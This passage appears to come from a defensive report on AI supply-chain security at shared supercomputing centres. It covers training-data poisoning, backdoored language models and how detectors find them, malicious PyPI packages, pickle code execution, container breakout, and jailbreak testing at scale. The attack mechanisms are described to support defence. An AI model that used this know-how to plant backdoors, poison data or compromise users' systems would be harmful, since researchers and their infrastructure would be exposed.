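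Adding clean data does not reliably prevent backdoors either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a small network that reads handwritten digits learned a backdoor only when its training data included clean examples as well as poisoned ones. The network presumably needed the clean digits to learn that its output should depend on the trigger.

For poison that lowers a model's general quality, there may be no single number of poisoned examples at which the damage becomes a concern. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the damage on clean text and found that it depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

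### What a shared copy adds

An outsider can add material to a web dataset but can't change the rest of it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) distinguishes this ability to contribute from the ability to make arbitrary changes. Users of a shared centre can often make arbitrary changes.

A research group that shares one copy of a dataset often makes the directory writable by all its members, so that anyone can add or repair files. Any member, or any malicious library that a member runs, can then alter the data. Marking the files read-only doesn't help much, because on Linux a user who can write to a directory can normally delete a file there and put another under the same name.

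Such an insider can change captions and labels, which the buyer of an expired domain can't. She can also choose files that a particular project will read. The 250 documents in the October 2025 study total about two megabytes of text in a corpus of about a terabyte.

An attacker can also tamper with the dataset after the centre has checked it. If she swaps in an altered file, waits for a training run to read it and then restores the original, a later inspection will find nothing wrong.

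A change to a shared copy of a dataset reaches every project that uses it. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call this common-mode exposure, meaning that organisations that seem independent can fail together because they rely on the same data or models. Two groups might find that their models agree and take this as confirmation, even though both models were trained on the same poisoned files.

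The read-only copies from the intake procedure are probably the most valuable control against insiders, because they work without anyone having to recognise poisoned examples. They still depend on the administrators and the intake account.

### Which defence stops which attack

**Hashes.** If a publisher computes a hash of each image when first collecting it, a downloader can reject any image that has changed since. This stops the expired-domain attack, and the maintainers of six datasets adopted it after hearing from Carlini and colleagues. The check also rejects a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the online images that didn't match had probably been resized or saved in another format. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a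 poisoned image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

The centre's own hashes can reveal that an insider has swapped a file if the job checks each file as it reads it and the group can't edit the list of hashes.

Hashes can't reveal malicious edits made before they were computed, so a Wikipedia copy that was published with such an edit will still match its hash. A delay can counter edits timed to get into a copy before editors revert them. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that volunteers undo 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. A centre can't impose this on Wikipedia, but it could compare two successive copies and leave out passages that appear in only one, though this would also remove some legitimate new text.

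**Provenance records** let a centre filter by source without judging the content. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Stripping comments would block their attack but also remove much genuine discussion. Provenance offers little protection when an attacker takes over a source the centre already trusts, such as an expired domain, because the address stays the same.

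**Deduplication.** Removing repeated documents should stop an attacker who publishes the same page hundreds of times. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, probably because the software compared whole documents and each poisoned comment was on a different page. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write poisoned text on thousands of topics in dozens of styles, which leaves few duplicates to find.

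**Outlier filters** look for examples unlike the rest, so they work best against crude poison such as random tokens. Fluent poison is much harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried several detectors, including a language model as judge. Most configurations found none of the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that can survive filtering. The filters it tested included a judge given a full description of the attack.

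*TraceGuard* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a filter that checks captioned images for patterns that a set of poisoned examples must share to influence training. The filter suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations. According to the paper, attackers could adapt to it, and it also removes good examples from clean datasets. Filters are worth running because they make attacks harder, but a centre shouldn't certify a dataset as free of poison just because it passed one.

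**Trigger searches.** After training, staff can search the model for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues describe tools that look for suspicious neurons and generate matching triggers, or that search for words likely to set off strange behaviour. Ordinary benchmarks can't replace these searches, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on their benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. A search for one rare string might miss a backdoor like theirs, which a whole family of ordinary file paths can activate.

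Biased answers contain no trigger to search for. Graf and colleagues detected the bias by swapping the two companies' names in otherwise identical answers and checking which version the model assigned a higher probability. This test needs few resources, but somebody has to guess which names to try.

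## Installing libraries and containers

In a traditional supercomputing centre, staff compile the common scientific programs, test them and publish them as modules, which users can load but not change. AI users seldom find everything they need in these modules. Their libraries change every few weeks, and one project may need hundreds of packages, most of them dependencies of the few the user requested. Schuppli and colleagues report that machine learning users are usually familiar with ready-made containers from the chip makers and add missing Python packages themselves. They install these packages in a virtual environment, a private folder of libraries, and mount it into the container when the job starts. The centre's staff don't normally review the containers or the added packages.

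Most of the packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 700 to 800 new projects there every day. Unless the user specifies a version, the standard installer, pip, normally fetches the newest compatible one.

### What a malicious package can reach

A Python package can run code during installation, when a program imports it, or every time Python starts. Attackers can do the last with a `.pth` file, which Python reads from the library folder at startup and which may contain code. A researcher who installs such a package will run the attacker's code the next time she starts any Python script in the same environment, even if she never uses the package.

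That code has all of her account's access, like any program she runs. If it submits a job in her name, the job keeps running after she logs out and looks like any other in the centre's records.

Malicious code can spread between users through shared software environments. Installing hundreds of packages takes time and storage, so a research group may keep one environment that all its members can write to. Malicious code running under one member's account can leave a startup file there, which runs under a colleague's account the next time he starts Python from that environment. If his account also has access to other projects' shared environments, the code may spread to those too. The attack needs only ordinary group permissions, not a flaw in the operating system.

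As with shared datasets, the remedy is a read-only copy that only a separate account can change. Members then have to wait for someone to add the package they want.

### Dependency confusion and torchtriton

An attacker can get a malicious package installed without breaking into anybody's account, through an attack called dependency confusion. In December 2022, PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, published nightly test versions on its own package index. These versions depended on torchtriton, a package from the same index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with that name to PyPI, the public index. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, explain that pip preferred the public package when users listed PyTorch's index as an extra source.

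The PyTorch team learned of the malicious package on 30 December and warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly version on Linux since 25 December. Users of the stable version were not affected. The malicious code ran only when a program imported the package. It collected environment variables, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and the contents of the user's SSH folder, which holds login keys. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. It then sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn names into network addresses. A firewall that blocks web traffic may still let DNS queries through.

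PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. A centre that distributes its own packages can avoid the problem by configuring pip to search only the centre's index and including approved public packages there.

### Package compromises in 2026

In 2026, attackers repeatedly took over packages that people already used. They twice compromised LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many language-model services.

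On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling the project's own. Many victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other AI tools depend on it.

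LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI probably has the better records, since it removed the versions. It estimates from the usual download rate that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that attackers got into LiteLLM's build system through Trivy, a security scanner. The build system ran Trivy without pinning its version, so it picked up a compromised release. All the build steps shared one environment, which gave the scanner access to the keys for publishing LiteLLM.

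Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the discovery of the malware to luck, because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine. The company that first reported the attack to PyPI had trouble warning others. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that someone used the project owner's account to close the public warning and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

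The second attack came on 21 October. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, another's to approve the release and a third's to delete the records. PyPI offered the malicious version for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and container images labelled "latest" contained it for about 50 minutes longer. The malicious version ran whenever Python started. Within about five hours of the theft, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials.

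Attackers then hijacked the Python package for Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on 17 November. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that one malicious version was available for 31 minutes and another for about 8 minutes. It estimates about 150 downloads based on the package's average download rate, so the real number could be quite different. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code also read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs. Under normal Linux permissions, it could do this only for programs running under the same account, which on a login node would include the user's other sessions.

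PyTorch Lightning, which organises training runs, is probably more common on supercomputers than either of these packages. Its maintainers announced on 30 April that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. Their notice, reprinted in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), omits how long the two versions were available and how many times they were downloaded.

### Package names that language models invent

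Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for people to install the package. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated by 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so today's rates are probably lower.

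Models often invent the same package names repeatedly, so an attacker can predict which names to register. When the researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time. To test whether people would install such a package, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty one called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept suggesting. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

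Users can protect themselves by checking a package's name against the project's own documentation before installing it. They can easily miss this step when an AI agent installs packages without asking.

### What a container keeps apart

Whether a container isolates a program from everything else on the machine depends on how the centre runs the container.

*Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (Beltre, Ogden and Pedretti, 2025) describes running language models at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Apptainer, one of the container programs used there, by default runs a container as the user who started it and gives it access to that user's home directory. A malicious package in the container can therefore read the user's login keys, just as it could outside. These defaults also made the container for vLLM, a popular inference server, crash at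 startup, because its developers expected a more isolated environment. The team's working command keeps the home directory out of the container and clears the environment variables inherited from the user's session.

The same options would be a sensible default for other software from outside. Some programs will then fail because they expect settings or a licence file in the home directory, and users will have to mount those files individually. A malicious package can still reach whatever the user mounts, including the project data the job needs.

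Containers in a centre also need fast access to the hardware. Beltre and colleagues run vLLM in Podman, another container program, and give it the host's network and every GPU on the node. Any code in the container can therefore connect to services that the node can reach and send commands to the GPU driver, which runs partly in the host kernel shared by all containers on the node. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which code escapes from a container to the host or to others' memory.

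The software that connects containers to GPUs has had flaws of this kind. In July 2025, the security company Wiz described one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which prepares containers to use NVIDIA GPUs. The toolkit runs a helper program on the host as the container starts. The helper accepted environment variables set by the container image, including one that tells Linux to load an extra library into a program. An attacker could put a malicious library in the image and have the helper load it with administrator rights on the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8.

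On a shared node, an attacker with those rights could access other users' jobs and files. The danger was greatest where the helper ran as administrator, as it does under many cloud-style container services. A centre that starts containers entirely under the user's own account would probably have been much less exposed. Administrators therefore need to know which version of the toolkit they have, which container programs use it, and with what privileges.

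### How the controls compare

A centre can check software in several ways before users run it. The table applies these checks to three of the attacks above and to an invented name that an attacker registered months earlier. It assumes that users can't bypass the checks.

| Control | torchtriton, 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror with a seven-day wait | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Misses it, unless staff approve each package |
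| Lockfile with hashes, made before the attack | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | No help if the user locks the fake package |
| Image scanning | Usually misses it until someone reports it | Same | Same | Same |
| Signature check | Only if PyTorch's packages had signatures | Could flag it if the project already signed its releases | Accepts the signature | Misses it if the user trusts the fake publisher |
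| Component list | Helps find affected users afterwards | Same | Same | Same |

**Internal mirrors.** The centre keeps its own copies of public packages and configures pip to install from them. It can then delay new releases and block packages with unfamiliar names. Someone has to maintain the mirror and handle requests, and researchers will look for a way around it if requests take days. Users with direct internet access, as on Alps, can switch pip back to PyPI. A centre without a mirror can set pip or uv, another installer, to wait before installing new releases, but users can override that too.

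A lockfile lists every package in an environment, with its exact version and a hash of its file. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. The common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output is not a proper lockfile, according to PyPI. A locked environment also makes experiments easier to repeat, but it keeps old flaws until someone updates it. An update made during an attack will record the malicious file as the correct one.

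The same principle applies to container images. LiteLLM's official image escaped the March attack because its build used fixed package versions. During the October attack, anyone who downloaded the image labelled "latest" got the malicious build. Users can avoid this by requesting an image by its hash.

**Image scanning.** Scanners compare the software in an image with lists of known vulnerabilities. Sandia copies outside images into local registries and scans those intended for production, and CSCS encourages users to choose registries that scan images. *An analysis of security vulnerabilities in container images for scientific data analysis* (Kaur, Dugré and colleagues, 2021) found hundreds of known vulnerabilities in images used for neuroscience. Updating the software eliminated about two-thirds of them, and removing unused packages also helped.

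The danger is smaller than the raw count implies, since a job may never use most of the flawed software. A scan of the image also misses packages that users mount from their own directories, which is a common way to add Python libraries at CSCS. Scanning those directories too would find them, but it would mean reading many small files on the parallel filesystem. The scanner itself needs a fixed version and no access to publishing keys, as the March attack showed.

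**Signed builds.** A signature can show that a release came from the project's usual build system. The March attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build system, so a signature check could have exposed the attack, but LiteLLM didn't start signing its container images until afterwards. In October, according to LiteLLM, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The container image's build record named a source repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, so checking the source as well as the signature might have caught this. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which leaves no key for attackers to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign malicious releases.

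A **component list**, or software bill of materials, records what is in an image or environment, including dependencies that nobody chose directly. When a malicious version is reported, staff can search the lists for it instead of opening thousands of directories. The lists don't block anything, and they need regular updates because users keep installing packages.

Centres should also limit what a malicious package can steal and where it can send it, since any of these controls can fail. Help Net Security reports that Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends credentials that expire within an hour and a list of approved outside addresses. Restricting compute nodes to approved addresses would have blocked the agent-framework malware's single upload, unless the list included the public service that received it. Stopping a package like torchtriton would also require controlling DNS.

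### What a seven-day wait costs

A waiting period protects users from malicious releases but also delays security fixes. An invented example gives a sense of the trade-off.

Suppose that users at a centre install the newest version of a popular package 50 times a day, that attackers compromise ten such packages a year, and that each malicious release is available for two and a half hours, about as long as LiteLLM's in March. An average attack would then reach about 5.2 installations (50 × 2.5/24). That adds up to 52 a year, all of which would be prevented by waiting seven days before installing a new release.

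Now suppose that packages of this kind receive 20 security fixes a year, and that each delayed fix leaves 50 installations vulnerable for an extra week. If attackers compromise 1% of the vulnerable installations in that week, waiting causes 20 × 50 × 0.01 = 10 compromises a year. It prevents 52, so it is worthwhile. At a rate of 5.2%, waiting causes as many compromises as it prevents, and at any higher rate the centre would be safer without it.

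The rate is probably low for a batch job that accepts no outside requests, but it could be much higher for an inference server on the internet. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can immediately work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes, and it plans to give some customers the most serious fixes before publishing them. This may have happened to LiteLLM itself during the October attack, when it suspected that the intruder had entered its internal system through a recently patched flaw. It later said that some of its early conclusions were wrong.

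If staff approve urgent fixes after one day instead of seven, the 10 break-ins in the example fall to between one and two. They should first check that the flaw is listed in an independent vulnerability database, because an attacker can easily describe a malicious release as a security fix.

A one-day wait for everything would also have prevented all 52 malicious installations in the example. A longer wait helps with attacks that take longer to discover. PyTorch's warning about torchtriton covered about five days, so the three-day wait that PyPI uses as an example might have let some users install it. If a malicious release goes unnoticed for ten days, it is installed 500 times without a wait and 150 times with a seven-day wait.

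Waiting to install new releases works only if somebody examines them during the wait. If every user waited, a bug like the one that exposed the March attack might not crash anyone's machine until the wait was over. Security companies reduce this problem by checking new packages. Three of them caught the malicious versions of agent-framework, which PyPI then removed within about half an hour of their release.

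## Loading models that others have trained

A model usually reaches a centre separately from the packages that run it. A researcher downloads it from a hub such as Hugging Face as a folder of files: the weights, a configuration, a tokenizer, and sometimes Python code. Opening one of these files may run an attacker's code, much as importing a malicious package does. Even if every file opens safely, somebody may have trained a backdoor into the weights. Safe formats and settings prevent most attacks through code, but no available test reliably finds a backdoor.

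### Why opening a pickle file runs a program

Pickle, the format that makes some NumPy files dangerous, is Python's built-in way to save an object from a program's memory. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. To rebuild an array of weights, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the name of a function from the file and imports that function.
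2. It reads the function's arguments, such as the place where the numbers are stored.
3. It calls the function with those arguments and keeps the result, which is the finished array.
4. It attaches the array to the model and moves on to the next part.

The library that saved the model normally specified a harmless function. But the interpreter accepts almost any function that Python can import, including one that runs a command on the operating system. If an attacker has put such a function in the file, Python calls it in step 3, before the user's program receives a model to inspect. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

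People have known about this danger since at least 2011, but pickle is still common because PyTorch's standard save function uses it, and projects often save their own checkpoints this way too. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and 21% had no other format. Developers of large language models have mostly moved to safer formats, but people who fine-tune those models sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings.

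Known malicious models are rare. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one scan that found 91 among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face (about one in 8,400) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (about one in 900). Both counts are probably too low, since a scan can count only what its detector recognises. Some of the files that researchers have found steal credentials, and others open a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

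### Scanners and restricted loading

A scanner looks for signs of known attacks, such as the names of dangerous functions. A restricted loader allows only the functions on a permitted list. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. One of the loaders was their own PickleBall, which analyses a library's source code to determine which functions its models need.

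| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Permits a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits the functions that the library needs | 0 | 51 |

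ModelTracer, which also produced the count of 14 malicious models, missed so many here partly because it ignores file reads and writes. This gap is serious in a shared centre, where a malicious file could do harm just by reading a login key or altering a colleague's data.

Scanners do worse against an attacker who prepares for them. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, two scanners caught none of 3,000 purpose-built malicious files, and a third caught them all but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless ones. Some of the malicious files also got past PyTorch's restricted loading, but only if the victim had already installed a malicious package, which could have attacked the victim's account without the file.

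Restricted loading is therefore the better default, although less convenient. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would not load. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their own models keep working. A user of such a library may wrongly think PyTorch's default protects her.

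The restricted mode has also had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 even if the user had turned the mode on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made restricted loading the default. Container images with older versions are still exposed, even if their scripts use restricted loading, so a centre that recommends it should also require version 2.6 or later.

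### What safetensors leaves outside the file

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file starts with a list of arrays, giving each one's name, shape and number type, and the rest of the file holds the numbers. The loader copies them into memory without calling any function named in the file. An attacker therefore can't use the weights file to run code unless the loader has a flaw. Independent auditors have judged the format secure.

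Many repositories keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors one, and a program may open the pickle copy by mistake. A safetensors file also doesn't contain the code that turns its numbers into a working model. That code usually comes from an installed library, but a new type of model may come with its own Python code, which the library runs if the user sets an option to trust it. This custom code has all of the user's access, and safetensors offers no protection against it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms.

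Configuration files can enable attacks that the model format would otherwise prevent. In one known attack, a configuration directs the library to a separate pickle file. Keras has a related problem with its Lambda layers, which let a model include small Python functions. Versions after 2.12 have a safe mode that blocks them. However, Smith and Ingram warn that Keras still uses the vulnerable code for files from older versions, so an attacker can bypass safe mode by supplying a model in the old format.

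Most chat models also come with a template, which arranges the user's message and any instructions in the layout the model learned during training. These templates are usually written for Jinja2, the engine whose sandbox flaw affected dataset loaders. Even a template that runs no harmful code can add words to every request, including the trigger for a backdoor.

A hub identifies a model by the owner's account name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account and somebody else registers the same account name, old scripts may download the new owner's files. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this attack could work through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, whose catalogues still listed models under abandoned names. The attack resembles buying expired domains to poison image datasets. A script that requests an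 exact version by its hash will fail instead of loading the replacement.

### Why file scanners can't find a backdoor

A scanner that searches for function names or commands cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights. A backdoored model can have arrays with the same names and shapes as those of a clean model, and differ only in some of the numbers. Nobody can tell what a single number does, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of them acting together. A detector therefore has to run the model or look for statistical patterns in its weights.

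In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

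Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge, because the possible inputs are too many to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a flaw. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is unsolved too, so a centre that finds one should discard the model. (Some backdoors survive further training, as a later section explains.)

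### How well the detectors work

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It gives the model only the special markers that normally surround a chat message. A backdoored model often responds by outputting some of the training examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases from this output and tries them in other prompts. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output tends to be much more predictable. The scanner ranks the phrases by these signs.

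AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a strong result, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

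False alarms matter because nearly all the models a centre screens will be clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Staff who screened 1,000 models would have to investigate about 50 false alarms to find at most one real backdoor.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It works less well for open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for that task, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. If the trigger is an idea rather than a phrase, there may also be little text for the model to reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry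 Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. Their most successful method tried each of about 24,000 random tokens in some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 test configurations, but the researchers had added it to the list of candidates, so this result shows only how well the method recognises a trigger that is already on the list. Methods that searched for the trigger from scratch never recovered it and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

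Two studies from November 2026 show that backdoor detectors can easily flag clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In one test, its method detected all 50 backdoored models but also flagged two of six clean ones, which had been trained with smaller steps than the rest. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. Models on a public hub were trained in far more varied ways, so a centre should expect more false alarms caused by differences in training. An early version of the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models in its first panel but rated all five clean ones suspicious.

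Monitoring a model in use may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a monitor for fine-tuned models that caught 93% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. That error rate could still mean hundreds of false alerts a day on a service with 100,000 daily requests. The monitor also can't certify a model before anyone uses it.

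### Testing models on a supercomputer

A supercomputing centre is well placed to test a model's behaviour because it can run the model many times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has built a tool called Photon to do this on its Frontier supercomputer. Jamison (2026), in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*, reports that it can run around 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour and keep thousands of GPUs more than 95% busy. Photon starts with attacks from published research and adjusts them to find new weaknesses in the model. Many copies of the search run at once and share results until the attacks stop getting more effective.

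These tests measure how well a model resists known attacks and variations on them. They are not designed to find hidden triggers, but they could provide a clue. Hughes and colleagues found that planting a backdoor can make a model easier to jailbreak in general, so a fine-tuned model that fails far more often than the original model is worth examining more closely.

Even at Photon's speed, guessing works only for simple triggers. Testing every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary on 150 prompts would take 15 million prompts, or about ten days. That might be worthwhile for an important model, since Microsoft found that a single token from a longer trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. If the model responds only to an exact sequence of three tokens, trying all 10<sup>15</sup> possibilities once would take almost two million years. In either case, the testers also have to recognise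 the bad behaviour when it appears.

Ordinary conversation is also unlikely to trigger a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The loop exposed the backdoor in 1 of 190 rounds with a Llama model and 10 of 142 with a Qwen model. The clean Llama model produced two false alarms in 193 rounds.

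### An admission procedure for a shared catalogue

A centre can reduce both dangers by keeping a catalogue of models that staff have converted and tested. The procedure is similar to the one for taking in datasets, but adds a behaviour test.

1. **Pin a version.** Staff request one exact version by its hash, download the whole folder and keep the same records as for a dataset. Someone then has to watch for corrected versions, since the catalogue won't pick them up automatically.

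2. **Verify the signature.** This has to happen before conversion, because a signature applies only to the exact files that the publisher signed. The model-signing standard of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), publishers can sign with a simple key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking signatures at download is still a manual task, so staff need to build it into their own scripts.

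A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that a Sigstore signature doesn't show which registry delivered the files. A valid signature also doesn't show that the model is safe. An honest developer may unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, and an attacker who takes over a publisher's release process can sign a malicious version, as happened in the second of the two LiteLLM attacks, on 21 October 2026.

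Staff should also check which files the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent that attack. Many models on public hubs are unsigned, so a centre that requires signatures will have a small catalogue.

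3. **Convert in isolation.** If the weights are in pickle format, staff open them in the same kind of isolated job that converts datasets, trying restricted loading first, and save them as safetensors. Malicious code that runs anyway can still write to the output folder. A second job that has never opened the pickle file should therefore check that the output is valid safetensors and contains the expected arrays.

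Conversion doesn't remove a backdoor, and it leaves the configuration, template and custom code unchanged. Staff can compare the configuration and template with the original developer's versions. They have to read any custom code or wait until a maintained library supports the model, which is probably the slowest part of the procedure.

4. **Test behaviour.** Staff run a backdoor scanner, a set of jailbreak tests and some tasks that resemble the intended use. A coding model, for instance, needs tests that check whether it adds commands to download and run something. The results should list the tests and their known error rates, because a label such as "safe" would promise more than any of them can show.

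Centres should test the version of a model that users will run. Many centres quantise models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Smith and Ingram cite research in which quantisation activates hidden behaviour, so a model could pass every test at full precision and misbehave once quantised. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production. Approval is also a good time to check that the version being approved is the one that was tested.

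5. **Store read-only.** The finished model goes into a read-only directory, as datasets do. Since the publisher's signature no longer matches the converted files, the centre signs them itself and keeps a record that links them to the originals. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every later change needs new hashes and a new signature, and that the work grows with the size of the model. For a catalogue this is manageable. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which a single process can hash in about 70 seconds at 2 gigabytes per second.

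One shared copy also saves storage when many groups use the same model. But a missed backdoor in that copy reaches every group, as it would in a shared dataset, so the centre needs a record of which projects loaded which version.

Users will still want models that the catalogue doesn't have, especially in the weeks after a major release. The centre can let them run the conversion job themselves. This does nothing about backdoors, but it takes much less staff time than full admission and keeps pickle files away from researchers' own accounts.

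## Separating training jobs on shared nodes, networks and accelerators

Training jobs in a shared centre run on the same machines and networks as other people's jobs, even if the centre has checked every dataset, library and model they use. Developers of distributed training software mostly assume that only a job's own processes can reach the software, so the centre's operator has to stop other processes from reaching it.

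### How a training job comes together

In the first section's example, the researcher's job runs 256 copies of her training program on 64 nodes. Slurm gives each copy a number from 0 to 255, the total number of copies, and the address and port where copy 0 will accept connections.

In PyTorch, copy 0 opens that port and uses it to share a small table of names and values. The other 255 copies connect, enter their own network addresses and look up the others'. All the copies then connect to one another over the interconnect and start training. At each step, every copy works through its own batch of examples and computes gradients, the numbers that determine how much to change each weight. The copies average their gradients so that they all make the same change. A long run may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times.

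Slurm verifies a researcher's identity when she submits a job script, but PyTorch makes no such check when the job's processes connect to each other. PyTorch's security policy says its distributed functions have no authorisation and send messages unencrypted, for performance reasons. It warns that anyone who can reach these functions over the network may be able to run code with the user's permissions, and tells users to keep them on a trusted network. A centre's internal network isn't trusted in this sense if hundreds of other users can run programs on it.

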